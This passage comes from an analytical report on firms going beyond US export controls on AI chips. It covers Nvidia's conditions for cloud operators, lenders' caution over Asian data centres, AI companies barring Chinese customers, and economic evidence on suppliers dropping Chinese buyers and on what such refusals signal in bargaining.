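The condition that Nvidia set for its cloud customers about two weeks before the November rule is a better candidate for anticipation, because renting to Chinese companies still needed no licence. Reports disagree about what Nvidia asked for. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, says operators were to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. Udinmwen describes a threshold for revenue, and Stan's later article refers to the share of an operator's chips. An operator could pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it rents 45 per cent of its chips to Chinese companies, which pay 30 per cent more per chip than its other tenants. It would pass a test based on chips but fail one based on revenue, because 51.5 per cent of its revenue would come from Chinese companies.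 Nvidia's staff gave the instructions orally, so operators may also have had to guess what was required. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the condition was mandatory.

An operator could also meet a limit on the Chinese share without refusing anybody. If it had 5,000 chips and rented 4,000 of them to Chinese companies, it could keep every Chinese tenant by buying about 3,200 more chips, presumably from Nvidia, and renting those to others.

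The condition would, however, have stopped new data centres that existed only to serve one Chinese company. Those were the most conspicuous cases and the most likely to embarrass Nvidia in Congress, so the condition fits a wish to reduce political exposure at least as well as an attempt to predict the text of the rule. The restriction was still real. Operators in Asia expected it to cause commercial difficulties, and a small operator may be unable to borrow enough to avoid it by expanding.

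### Halted servers and the reseller ban

A week after licences became compulsory for advanced chips going to five countries, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of them, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on three people who did not know whether the halt was temporary. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship.

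Nvidia's halt was mostly compulsory, because a seller without a licence had to stop. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) notes that one executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply for one. The halt went further than the rule only if it also covered American companies' data centres in the region, which need a report but no licence, or shipments already on their way. Those shipments are allowed to arrive until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by the chip analysts of that name. The press has not reported whether Nvidia made exceptions for the data centres or the shipments.

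Dell and Supermicro are responsible for their own exports, and their own lawyers might have cleared some of these orders. But both companies depend on Nvidia for chips, so they followed its instruction. A chip designer's caution can therefore stop sales that server makers would otherwise have made.

CNBC reported on 26 November, citing two people, that chip sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese tenants. This goes well beyond the rule. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so an operator reaches the threshold of 12,000,000 at about 330 chips, or 42 of the usual eight-chip servers. A neocloud in Japan that rents ten such servers to a Chinese company needs no licence for them, and neither does its supplier, but the sellers would still refuse to supply it.

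The condition makes less difference in Malaysia or Thailand, because a local neocloud needs a licence for its chips regardless of who its tenants are. A seller there may prefer to spend its time on licence applications that will probably succeed.

Sellers have reasons to prefer a total ban on Chinese tenants to a limit. A ban is easier to check, and a customer can agree to it in one line of a contract. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, adds that if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

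Two people cannot speak for the whole trade, so it is unclear how common the ban is, and some sellers may have used the rule as a reason to favour customers they already preferred. Still, the market has moved as one would expect. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have come up for sale since 19 November, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and that B300 rental prices fell by about 7 per cent in a month. A fall of that size suggests operators can find other tenants by charging slightly less.

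Not all operators are pulling back. Those that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February to get a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If operators do that to stay under the threshold, they will be designing their operations to fit the rule, much as Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fit export limits.

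### Banks and other lenders

A bank does not export anything by financing a data centre. The regulations forbid anyone to finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, but this does not prevent loans to operators with lawful tenants. Lenders still have reason to care about export controls, because they could face penalties themselves or lose money if the borrower's tenant leaves.

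The second risk alone can stop a loan. Suppose a fund lends $300 million for chips and earns three percentage points more than the money costs it, or $9 million a year. If a new rule drives out the main tenant, the fund recovers 70 per cent of the loan and loses $90 million. The fund breaks even if the chance of that in a given year is about 9 per cent. The operator's owners might accept a higher chance because they keep the profits in a good year, while the lender earns at most $9 million.

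The American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan acted before the rule came out. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they had added a clause to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. The clause made the borrower responsible for following US export controls and could let the banks declare a default if they found a breach. Bloomberg published its report on 18 November, but its sources said the banks had added the clause before the press reported a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the founder of Megaspeed. Those press reports came at least several days before the rule.

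The banks had a particular reason to worry about Bridge, which had sold computing power in Malaysia to Megaspeed. US officials are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling, which the company denies. Bridge told lenders in February that it had replaced Megaspeed with another tenant. The clause may have been a response to that history and had little to do with the coming rule. The banks were also willing to lend, as long as they could get out of the loan.

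The decision came from the banks' head offices in New York. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their terms, and that American banks had more to lose if things went wrong. German banks likewise cut back most under sanctions where the authorities could punish them.

That difference narrowed within days. By 25 November, according to Faisal's summary of a later Bloomberg report, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and the main Singaporean banks were all reviewing their data-centre clients. The report named four loans that faced delays, extra checks or missing lenders. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) gives details of the last one.

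| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some held off while they made further checks |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | At least one bank declined |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reassessed it; five discussed pulling out |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent (expected) | A private credit fund stepped back |

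The four deals add up to Bloomberg's headline total of $7.8 billion. Bridge accounts for 85 per cent of that, but its $6.6 billion is the size to which it wanted its loan to grow, so part of the total is an expansion that lenders had never agreed to. Bloomberg did not report that any of the deals had collapsed. Lenders have provided more than $49 billion to data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's article in Spanish.

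Much of this caution would make sense even if lenders faced no legal risk. Some lenders now require the borrower to hold an export licence before it can draw the money. A Thai data centre without a licence may have no chips, and a lender would be foolish to pay for them in advance. Refusing a loan because the borrower has one lawful Chinese tenant below the threshold would be overcompliance, but all four borrowers seem to depend on Chinese companies far above it.

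The rule has also affected transactions it does not prohibit. *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese digest of the same news, reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, has paused its plan to list shares in the United States. It also reports that a deal by the Singaporean bank DBS to pass on the risk of about $1 billion of loans to investors has slowed.

Analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote on 24 November that lenders and operators would probably remain wary even if the government reversed the rule immediately, and loan bankers in Singapore expected delays of six to twelve months. Both forecasts date from the first week, when nobody knew how BIS would treat licence applications. A few approvals before February could shorten the delays considerably.

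*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, gives the largest estimate of the damage, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It describes supply chains and capital markets as "putting the brakes on anything related to China". Adding this figure to Bloomberg's $7.8 billion could count the same disruption twice, because a delayed loan and a delayed cloud contract can belong to the same data centre. The SemiAnalysis figure also combines delays with cancellations, and contracts that now need a licence with contracts that firms dropped out of caution, so overcompliance accounts for an unknown part of the disruption it measures since 19 November.

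### The large cloud companies

The biggest American cloud companies had the longest notice that the government might limit their Chinese business. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained powerful AI models. Members of Congress introduced bills to bring remote access under export controls, and the House passed one in January 2026.

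Companies mostly kept selling. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 institutions that had sought restricted American chips or AI services through the cloud. Several named Amazon's cloud service, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Amazon said it complied with the law, which allowed renting out the chips. At about the same time, Oracle was renting ByteDance Nvidia chips located in the United States.

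Large clouds had less to fear from a future rule than neoclouds did. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips and a queue of customers can rent a departing tenant's machines to someone else within days, so it loses little by waiting for the law to change. BIS had also published opinions that the regulations didn't cover cloud computing. A neocloud that has built a site for one Chinese tenant would lose much more if a rule came, but without that tenant it might have no business. Neither kind of company had a strong reason to refuse Chinese customers early, and the pressure to refuse them came mostly from suppliers and lenders.

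The government required some customer checks before November 2026, but only from a narrow group. Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters applying to send H200s to China to list remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are. A firm that collects this list for its application is therefore not overcomplying. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

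### Companies that sell access to models

Some of the clearest refusals came from companies that sell access to AI models, but these refusals probably had the least to do with export controls. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China by email that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. No American rule required this. Microsoft, which sold the same models through its cloud, said its service for eligible customers in China would not change. If existing or expected rules had driven OpenAI's decision, Microsoft should have felt much the same pressure.

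OpenAI had never included China on its list of supported countries, so it was enforcing its own policy more strictly. China requires companies to register public AI services, and OpenAI could not easily have done so. The previous month, OpenAI had reported that covert influence operations, including one from China, had used its models. OpenAI gave little explanation in its emails, so any of these could have been the reason. It probably lost some paying developers, and Chinese rivals quickly offered them free credits to switch.

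Anthropic went further in September 2025, barring any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region, wherever the customer operated. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the time, BIS had a control on exporting some models' weights but had announced that it would not enforce it. It had never controlled models' answers to users' questions.

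Anthropic's stated reasons included legal and regulatory risk, but it put more weight on security. It argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or help the military, and that the companies could use its models to train competing ones, which is a commercial concern as well as a security one. Anthropic was also publicly asking for stronger export controls, which a firm that only feared new rules would have little reason to do.

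Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned customers mostly does not count as overcompliance, because export rules do not seem to have been the main reason for it. Still, the company gave up a good deal of lawful business and drew a line very close to the one BIS uses for chips. The customers lose access just as they would under overcompliance, but a change in the export rules would probably not restore it.

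## Does going beyond the rules make the controls more effective?

A firm that refuses a lawful sale extends the reach of export controls without BIS having to write a rule or check a shipment. But BIS has left some trade open on purpose. It exempted recommender systems from its November 2026 rule, did not require licences for smaller rentals and agreed to review H200 sales to China case by case. A seller that refuses all Chinese business undoes those choices.

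Whether the extra coverage helps depends on the purpose of the controls. In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling described that purpose as "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country imposing them (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). For AI chips, the aim is to leave China's military and its leading AI developers with less advanced computing than they would otherwise have, at a cost that American and allied firms can bear.

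Suppose a seller refuses an order for Q chips, a share m of which would have gone to military or frontier AI work, and the buyer replaces a share s of the order elsewhere. The refusal then keeps m × (1 − s) × Q chips from the uses that worry Washington. For example, a seller could give up the same sales by refusing 1,000 chips to either an AI lab or a shopping site. If the lab would have used 60 per cent of its order for frontier work and can replace only a fifth of it, the refusal keeps 480 chips out of that work. If the shopping site would have used 5 per cent for such work and can replace nine-tenths of its order, the refusal keeps out only 5.

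Economists have produced a good deal of evidence on s and on the cost to sellers, but almost none on m, because customs and company records do not show what a buyer does with a chip.

### Chinese customers that American suppliers dropped

The most detailed evidence on how far suppliers go beyond export controls comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They studied what American companies did after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. They first published the study as *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* and revised it in February 2025.

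They collected the 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes added to the Entity List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List, which covers organisations that BIS thinks may put American goods to military use. To find the suppliers, they used FactSet Revere, a commercial database that records who sells to whom from company filings, press releases and news reports. They could link 92 of the organisations to suppliers, and 176 of those suppliers had a relationship with one of those 92 around the date it was listed.

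The event study follows each supplier from three years before its customer's first listing to three years after, and compares it with firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customer at the time. The two groups had followed similar paths before the listings, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the later differences.

| Outcome for American suppliers | Change after BIS listed one of their customers |
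|---|---|
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers, including listed ones | 77% to 101% more |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed | 45% to 75% more |
| New Chinese customers | 38% to 41% fewer |
| Customers worldwide | About 13% fewer |
| American customers | No clear change |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Share price in the 20 days after the listing | 2.5% lower than expected |

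Crosignani and colleagues write that the number of new Chinese customers fell by 60 to 68 per cent. But their coefficients run from −0.472 to −0.523, which imply a fall of 38 to 41 per cent (e^−0.523 − 1 ≈ −0.41, for example). They seem to have converted the coefficients as if they were positive.

Even at 41 per cent, the fall in new customers is better evidence of caution than the rise in broken relationships. Two of the three estimates for unlisted customers are only weakly significant, while all three for new customers are clearly significant. The fall in new customers also involves more firms. Over the whole sample, the average affected supplier ended about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years and began 1.2 new ones a year. On those averages, a listing led it to lose very roughly one extra existing customer every four years and to gain one fewer new customer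 every two years.

The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Over the next three years, they gained no significant number of American customers, and the shares of their customers in the European Union and in friendly Asian countries such as Japan and South Korea did not rise.

### What the study leaves open

Crosignani and colleagues offer two explanations for the wider break. Suppliers may have expected BIS to restrict more of their Chinese customers, which would be anticipation. Or they may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass their goods to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable. Dropping a customer for that reason may be ordinary compliance if the supplier has good grounds for suspicion. The study does not test how much each motive mattered.

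Chinese companies may also have started some of the breaks. A company that sees Huawei lose its American suppliers has reason to find other suppliers before it loses its own. The FactSet data do not show who ended a relationship. Companies that sold mainly to Huawei would also have needed fewer American parts once Huawei's business shrank. And since FactSet relies largely on what companies disclose, a supplier that became reluctant to name its Chinese customers could appear to have dropped them.

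Caution about China alone is unlikely to explain the 13 per cent fall in total customers. On average, only about 9 per cent of an affected supplier's customers were Chinese, so losing all of them would not have reduced the total by 13 per cent. These averages are rough, but many of the lost customers must have been in other countries. Similarly, a Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), found that after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected American firms also exported less of other products and less to other destinations. Overcompliance could explain part of that, but so could the loss of scale when a large customer disappears.

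Researchers could learn more by checking whether BIS later listed the customers that suppliers dropped. If it often did, the suppliers were closing gaps before officials did; otherwise, they were giving up sales for little benefit to the controls.

The study is also weaker evidence about AI chips than some policy papers suggest. Its share-price estimate pools 250 events between 2010 and 2022, and most of the listed customers were in telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment. Its data on customers end in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after BIS announced new controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* nevertheless attributes the suppliers' losses to those controls.

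### Trade after the October 2022 rule

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, is more directly about the chip rules. It uses monthly exports of 32 types of chips, chipmaking tools and materials from January 2017 to August 2024. It compares controlled products going to China with uncontrolled products and with other destinations, before and after four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023.

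| Exporter | Chips to China | Chipmaking tools to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% lower | No clear change |
| European Union | No clear change | 139% higher |
| Japan | 16% lower | 65% higher |
| Singapore | 37% higher | 94% higher |
| Taiwan | 26% lower | 38% lower |

The chip estimates for the United States and Japan are only weakly significant. They are also hard to interpret, because customs codes are much broader than the controls. The code for processors covers both an H100 and the chip in a washing machine, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the American decline the law required. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so many of them may not appear in American export figures.

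The results for tools are more informative. The October 2022 rule stopped American toolmakers from equipping China's most advanced plants, yet American tool exports to China did not fall relative to comparable trade. They almost certainly would have fallen if the toolmakers had also given up much lawful business. Despite any caution in the first weeks, the toolmakers seem to have sold nearly everything they were still allowed to sell.

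Their foreign rivals' sales of tools to China rose by 66 per cent on average across the six other exporters in the study, or about $11.5 billion a year, and the increase built up over about eight months. Bonnet and colleagues think that Chinese chipmakers were partly buying ahead of Dutch and Japanese controls, which Washington was lobbying for at the time. Both governments introduced controls during 2023, after Chinese buyers had been ordering heavily for months.

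This is a good argument for anticipatory overcompliance, because the sellers obeyed the law and China still stocked up on the machines that officials were about to restrict. But one cautious firm cannot prevent stockpiling unless it controls the supply. Suppose Chinese buyers normally order 20,000 chips a month and learn that a ban will start in six months. If they triple their orders and sellers fill them all, they get 360,000 chips instead of 120,000, an extra year's supply. A sole supplier could prevent this by keeping sales at the normal rate. If there are two suppliers and only one holds back, the buyers can still get all 360,000, as long as the other has enough spare capacity.

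Taiwan was the only exporter in the study whose sales of both chips and tools to China clearly fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with American chip companies and to the foreign direct product rule. The rule forced some of the decline, and Taiwanese firms may have cut sales further than it required, but the trade data can't show how much each contributed.

### Do refused buyers turn to Chinese suppliers?

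A refusal can also weaken the controls in the long run if it sends a buyer to a Chinese supplier, because the sale gives that supplier money and experience it can use to improve. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese firms formed 49 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers after being listed. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed, so the new Chinese suppliers roughly made up for the lost American ones.

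A firm that keeps the same number of suppliers may still get worse products. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58 per cent, its assets by 36 per cent and its workforce by 33 per cent, but had no significant effect on measures such as the solvency ratio, which may predict whether a firm survives. The true losses may be smaller, since a listed firm can move business to a new company that the data do not connect to it. Still, a fall of that size would be surprising if Chinese replacements were as good as the original products.

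Both studies concern firms that BIS had formally restricted. Overcompliance mostly affects other buyers, and the best evidence on them is about ordinary chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese companies have bought more domestic chips since 2022, and that the shift is clearest in older types. American controls mostly don't cover those chips, so buyers who switched could usually still have bought the foreign ones legally. Many may have switched because they no longer trusted foreign suppliers to keep delivering. One would expect overcompliance to cause that distrust, but the formal rules would too, and buyers also had reason to switch because Chinese chips were cheaper.

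Studies disagree about whether export controls lead affected firms to do more research. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues used large language models to analyse how firms respond to economic pressure from governments. They found that firms affected by export controls were especially likely to invest in research and development. Albertson and colleagues review several studies in which listed Chinese firms did more research or filed more patents. They also cite work on a 2007 American rule on exports with military uses, after which exposed Chinese firms increased their research spending by about half. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used firm-level data from 2015 to 2022 and found that listing did not raise research spending or its intensity.

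Patent counts depend heavily on where researchers look. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that Chinese applications to the American patent office fell by 9 to 40 per cent in fields under American restrictions. The paper suggests that Chinese firms had less reason to innovate for a smaller American market. But a company that expects to sell less in America also has less reason to seek patents there, however inventive it is. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that patent families, which link filings for the same invention in several countries, capture only 1 per cent of the patents filed in China.

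Even if refusals push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, this may not matter much, because Beijing had chosen self-sufficiency long before the refusals. Macchiavelli, in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate that CSIS published, calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" that makes China more independent, though he grants there is little evidence on the size of this effect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that China's drive predates the controls, and that what matters is whether China would have advanced faster without them.

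The dates support them. Bonnet and colleagues note that the Made in China 2025 plan aimed for domestic producers to supply 70 per cent of the Chinese chip market by 2025. They also note that the government's main chip fund raised about $20 billion in its first phase and began a second, of $28 billion, in 2019. According to CSIS, China's capacity to make older chips has been growing about four times as fast as world demand since 2014.

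But besides government money, a Chinese chipmaker needs customers that will put up with worse products while it improves, and a company that can freely buy foreign chips has little reason to do so. When foreign suppliers refuse lawful orders, they give their Chinese rivals such customers. No study has yet compared Chinese buyers whose suppliers were legally barred from selling to them with those whose suppliers stopped out of caution, so any estimate of the size of this effect is a guess. It is probably largest for older chips and the tools to make them, where Chinese products are close enough to serve as substitutes, and smallest for the best AI chips.

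### What caution costs sellers

Critics of the controls often cite the $130 billion that Crosignani and colleagues say American suppliers lost in market value. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses it to argue against a bill that would widen the controls. The figure is an average loss of $857 million multiplied by 156 affected suppliers. It includes the profits investors had expected from the newly restricted sales to listed customers, so overcompliance accounts for only part of it.

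The losses have not obviously weakened the suppliers' ability to innovate. Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers' investment in buildings and equipment held up, although their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average and banks cut their term loans. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares and found no substantial evidence that the controls had reduced research or patenting. The risk to innovation would grow if American firms gave up much more business. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which they lose almost the entire Chinese market, but trade figures up to 2024 show nothing close to a loss of that size.

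For AI chips, caution probably costs sellers less now than these studies imply. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues followed could not find new customers, but if Nvidia withholds a server from Singapore, it can sell it to someone else. Operators and their lenders bear more of the cost, and many are in countries whose help Washington needs, such as Japan, Malaysia and Singapore. Most of the disruption to phone and car chips since November comes from the rule itself, so foundries' overcompliance adds only the delays and refusals that go beyond what the rule requires.

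Export controls do much more harm when a firm cannot separate the customers a rule covers from those it does not. In June 2026 the US administration used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's leading AI models, then withdrew the order less than three weeks later. Lawfare explains that the order covered all non-US persons, including those living in the United States, so the company effectively had to shut off access worldwide. American customers lost a service that the order allowed them to use.

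### When early refusal helps

Early refusal is most useful when officials need time to write a rule and buyers can stock up in the meantime. BIS took sixteen months to control the H20, and Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of the chips in the final quarter alone. If Nvidia had held back, Chinese AI companies would have had far fewer chips for running their models, although some of that money would have gone to Huawei.

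| What matters | Refusal does most for the controls when | Refusal does least when |
|---|---|---|
| Other suppliers | One or two firms make the product and both hold back | A rival can fill the order |
| The customer's work | It trains leading AI models or works for the military | It sells phones, cars or consumer services |
| Storage | Buyers could stockpile the product before a ban | They use it as they buy it, like computing time |
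| The later rule | BIS adopts it and keeps it | BIS drops it, or grants licences freely |
| The seller's knowledge | It has specific doubts about one customer | It drops everyone from a country |

A foundry that turns away a leading Chinese AI chip designer meets most of the conditions in the middle column. Few other foundries can make the chips, and the designer's customers probably include the companies the controls target. Samsung and SK Hynix had a weaker case for keeping their used tools in warehouses, because the rules deliberately did not restrict many likely buyers. Holding the tools back might have slowed a buyer that meant to adapt them for more advanced chips, but it also encouraged other buyers to try Chinese equipment.

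A seller's refusal can be more accurate than a rule because the seller may know more about the customer. BIS sees a company's name and headquarters, while a chip seller's engineers may notice that an order makes no sense for the customer's stated business. If the seller refuses that order, it stops a sale that officials would probably have stopped too if they had known. A blanket ban doesn't use what the seller knows about individual customers.

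Sellers' refusal to supply neoclouds with any Chinese tenants is a harder case. The November rule counts unlinked data centres separately, so a large Chinese company could lawfully rent 700 H100s in each of 50 unconnected data centres, or 35,000 in all, if those sites had no other Chinese tenants. It could not easily train one large model on them, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. It could still use them to answer users' questions, since each server can handle requests on its own, and a ban on Chinese tenants prevents that.

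But most small tenants are not part of any such scheme. A company large enough to organise one could instead use a US data centre from abroad, which the rule still allows, or buy compliant chips and run them in China.

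## What does it do to the signals that governments and firms send?

Washington also uses export controls to bargain with Beijing, and Beijing studies them for clues about American intentions. Beijing can learn about those intentions from a measure only if Washington could have chosen otherwise. A Chinese company learns something about American policy when American officials decide to cut it off from a supplier, but if the supplier would have left whatever officials decided, the company learns only that the supplier was nervous.

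Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to want a narrow control or a broad one, and then sees suppliers refusing goods that no rule covers. If suppliers would refuse those goods with probability 0.9 under a broad policy and q under a narrow one, Beijing should put the probability that the policy is broad at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + q).

| Chance of refusals under a narrow policy (q) | Chance that the policy is broad, given refusals |
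|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50% |

If suppliers are so cautious that they refuse equally often under either policy, Beijing learns nothing about the policy from their refusals. The danger is that officials will misjudge how cautious suppliers are. If they assume that q, the chance of a refusal under the policy that isn't hostile, is 10 per cent but it is really 60, they will be about 90 per cent sure that the policy is hostile when the evidence justifies only about 60 per cent.

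### Why the threats that work are hard to see

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) defines economic coercion as a government threatening or acting to disrupt trade unless the target meets a stated demand. In its model, the target gives in or refuses, and if it refuses, the government either backs down or imposes the measure. Both sides lose trade once a measure is in force, so a target that would rather concede than suffer it does best to concede immediately. In the simplest version of the model, where both sides know each other's preferences, every threat succeeds and governments never have to impose sanctions.

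Governments do impose them, partly because they misjudge how much the target will endure. Another reason, which fits chips better, is that two rivals that expect more disputes both fear that conceding now will weaken them in the next one, so they may settle into a long deadlock.

If the model is right, studies that look only at sanctions in force miss most of the successes. The best-known collection of cases, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, covers 116 episodes from the twentieth century, with a reported success rate of 34 per cent. Only five of those episodes ended at the threat stage, and four of the five are classed as complete successes. Because five cases are too few to prove much, Drezner studied American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, which are better documented publicly. Many of those disputes ended before the United States imposed sanctions, and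 they produced significantly larger concessions than the disputes in which sanctions were imposed.

Most AI chip controls are not coercion in this sense. BIS wants to keep certain chips from China and does not offer to allow their sale in return for anything. Overcompliance can undermine a threat only where Washington is willing to trade a control away, as it did in 2025 with design software and Nvidia's H20 chip. Washington may do so again, since the current trade truce is due to expire in January 2027.

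A threat to restrict trade depends on the firms that would have to stop trading. *Imposing Sanctions* (Morgan and Bapat 2003) models a government and its own firms, some of which would rather keep selling to the target. If the government cannot make them stop, its threat is not credible. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2015) adds that a government may not want to make them stop, because under strict enforcement its firms lose market share to foreign rivals. A target that knows this has reason to resist the government's demands.

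When firms overcomply, their eagerness to leave makes a government's threat to cut off trade easier to believe, but it also makes it harder for the government to promise that trade will continue if the target gives way. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs such a promise, because a target that expects to suffer either way gains nothing by giving in.

### Costs that arrive before the bargain

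Suppose a threatened control would cost the target $10 billion and meeting the demand would cost it $7 billion, so the target should concede. If nervous firms have already pulled out, and conceding will not recover $4 billion of that loss, then conceding saves only the other $6 billion and the target should refuse. But if the firms would return as soon as the target conceded, conceding would still save the full $10 billion, and the early withdrawals would only have shown that the threat was serious.

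The losses from restricting business early can be large. In trade with Russia, about two-thirds of the losses that Egorov and colleagues measured were in trade that no sanction ever covered. But Western governments were not offering to spare particular products in return for concessions, so the firms did not undermine a negotiation.

Firms restricted very little business before the November 2026 chip rule, since Nvidia's 51 per cent condition covered only future contracts and TSMC did not stop early. Washington itself acted before bargaining, issuing the rule on 16 November, the week Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026), the administration was divided over how to regulate overseas chip sales and was preparing for a Chinese response.

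The problem may be bigger in the next round of talks. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so it could still soften the text as part of a deal. By that date, lenders and chip sellers will have turned away Chinese business for two months. If S&P is right that lenders would stay wary even after an immediate reversal, Washington would be offering relief that it could only partly deliver.

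### A narrow control that looks like a blockade

In an April 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described the chip controls as tailored measures and "not, as Beijing says, a 'technology blockade'". Suppliers can make such a claim hard to believe by restricting more than the rules require. Verdier warns that widespread overcompliance may make carefully targeted sanctions hard to distinguish from the old embargoes on whole countries.

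It is hard to show that this has happened with chips. Beijing has reasons to call American policy a blockade whether or not it believes the policy is one. Its complaints in November were also about what the rule itself required. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries. The rule does restrict that trade, so Guo could have made the accusation even if suppliers had done no more than the rule required.

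Chinese officials can read American regulations and ask about them through their embassy. An ordinary Chinese company that loses a supplier probably has less information. It may hear only that the order is on hold, and it cannot see whether BIS has sent the supplier a private letter. This uncertainty may be part of why Chinese companies have bought more domestic chips since 2022.

American policy would be hard to interpret even if firms followed the rules exactly. The November rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*), so a Chinese official cannot tell from the text how strict it will be and will learn more from the first licence decisions.

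### What an offer to relax is worth

An offer to relax a control is worth less if firms that stopped selling do not come back. The design-software makers restored access at once when BIS cancelled its letters in July 2025. Nvidia was also eager to resume sales of its H20 chip. It announced the same month that the US government had assured it of licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to talks over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

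This time Chinese buyers largely avoided the H20. Lutnick had said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Bloomberg reported in August that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid it. In November Nvidia's chief financial officer told investors that H20 sales in the latest quarter had been about $50 million and that large orders "never materialized". H20 sales had been roughly 90 times as high in the quarter when the controls began.

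The stronger H200 is a better test because Chinese companies plainly wanted it. Trump cleared its sale in December 2025, and the Commerce Department approved around ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

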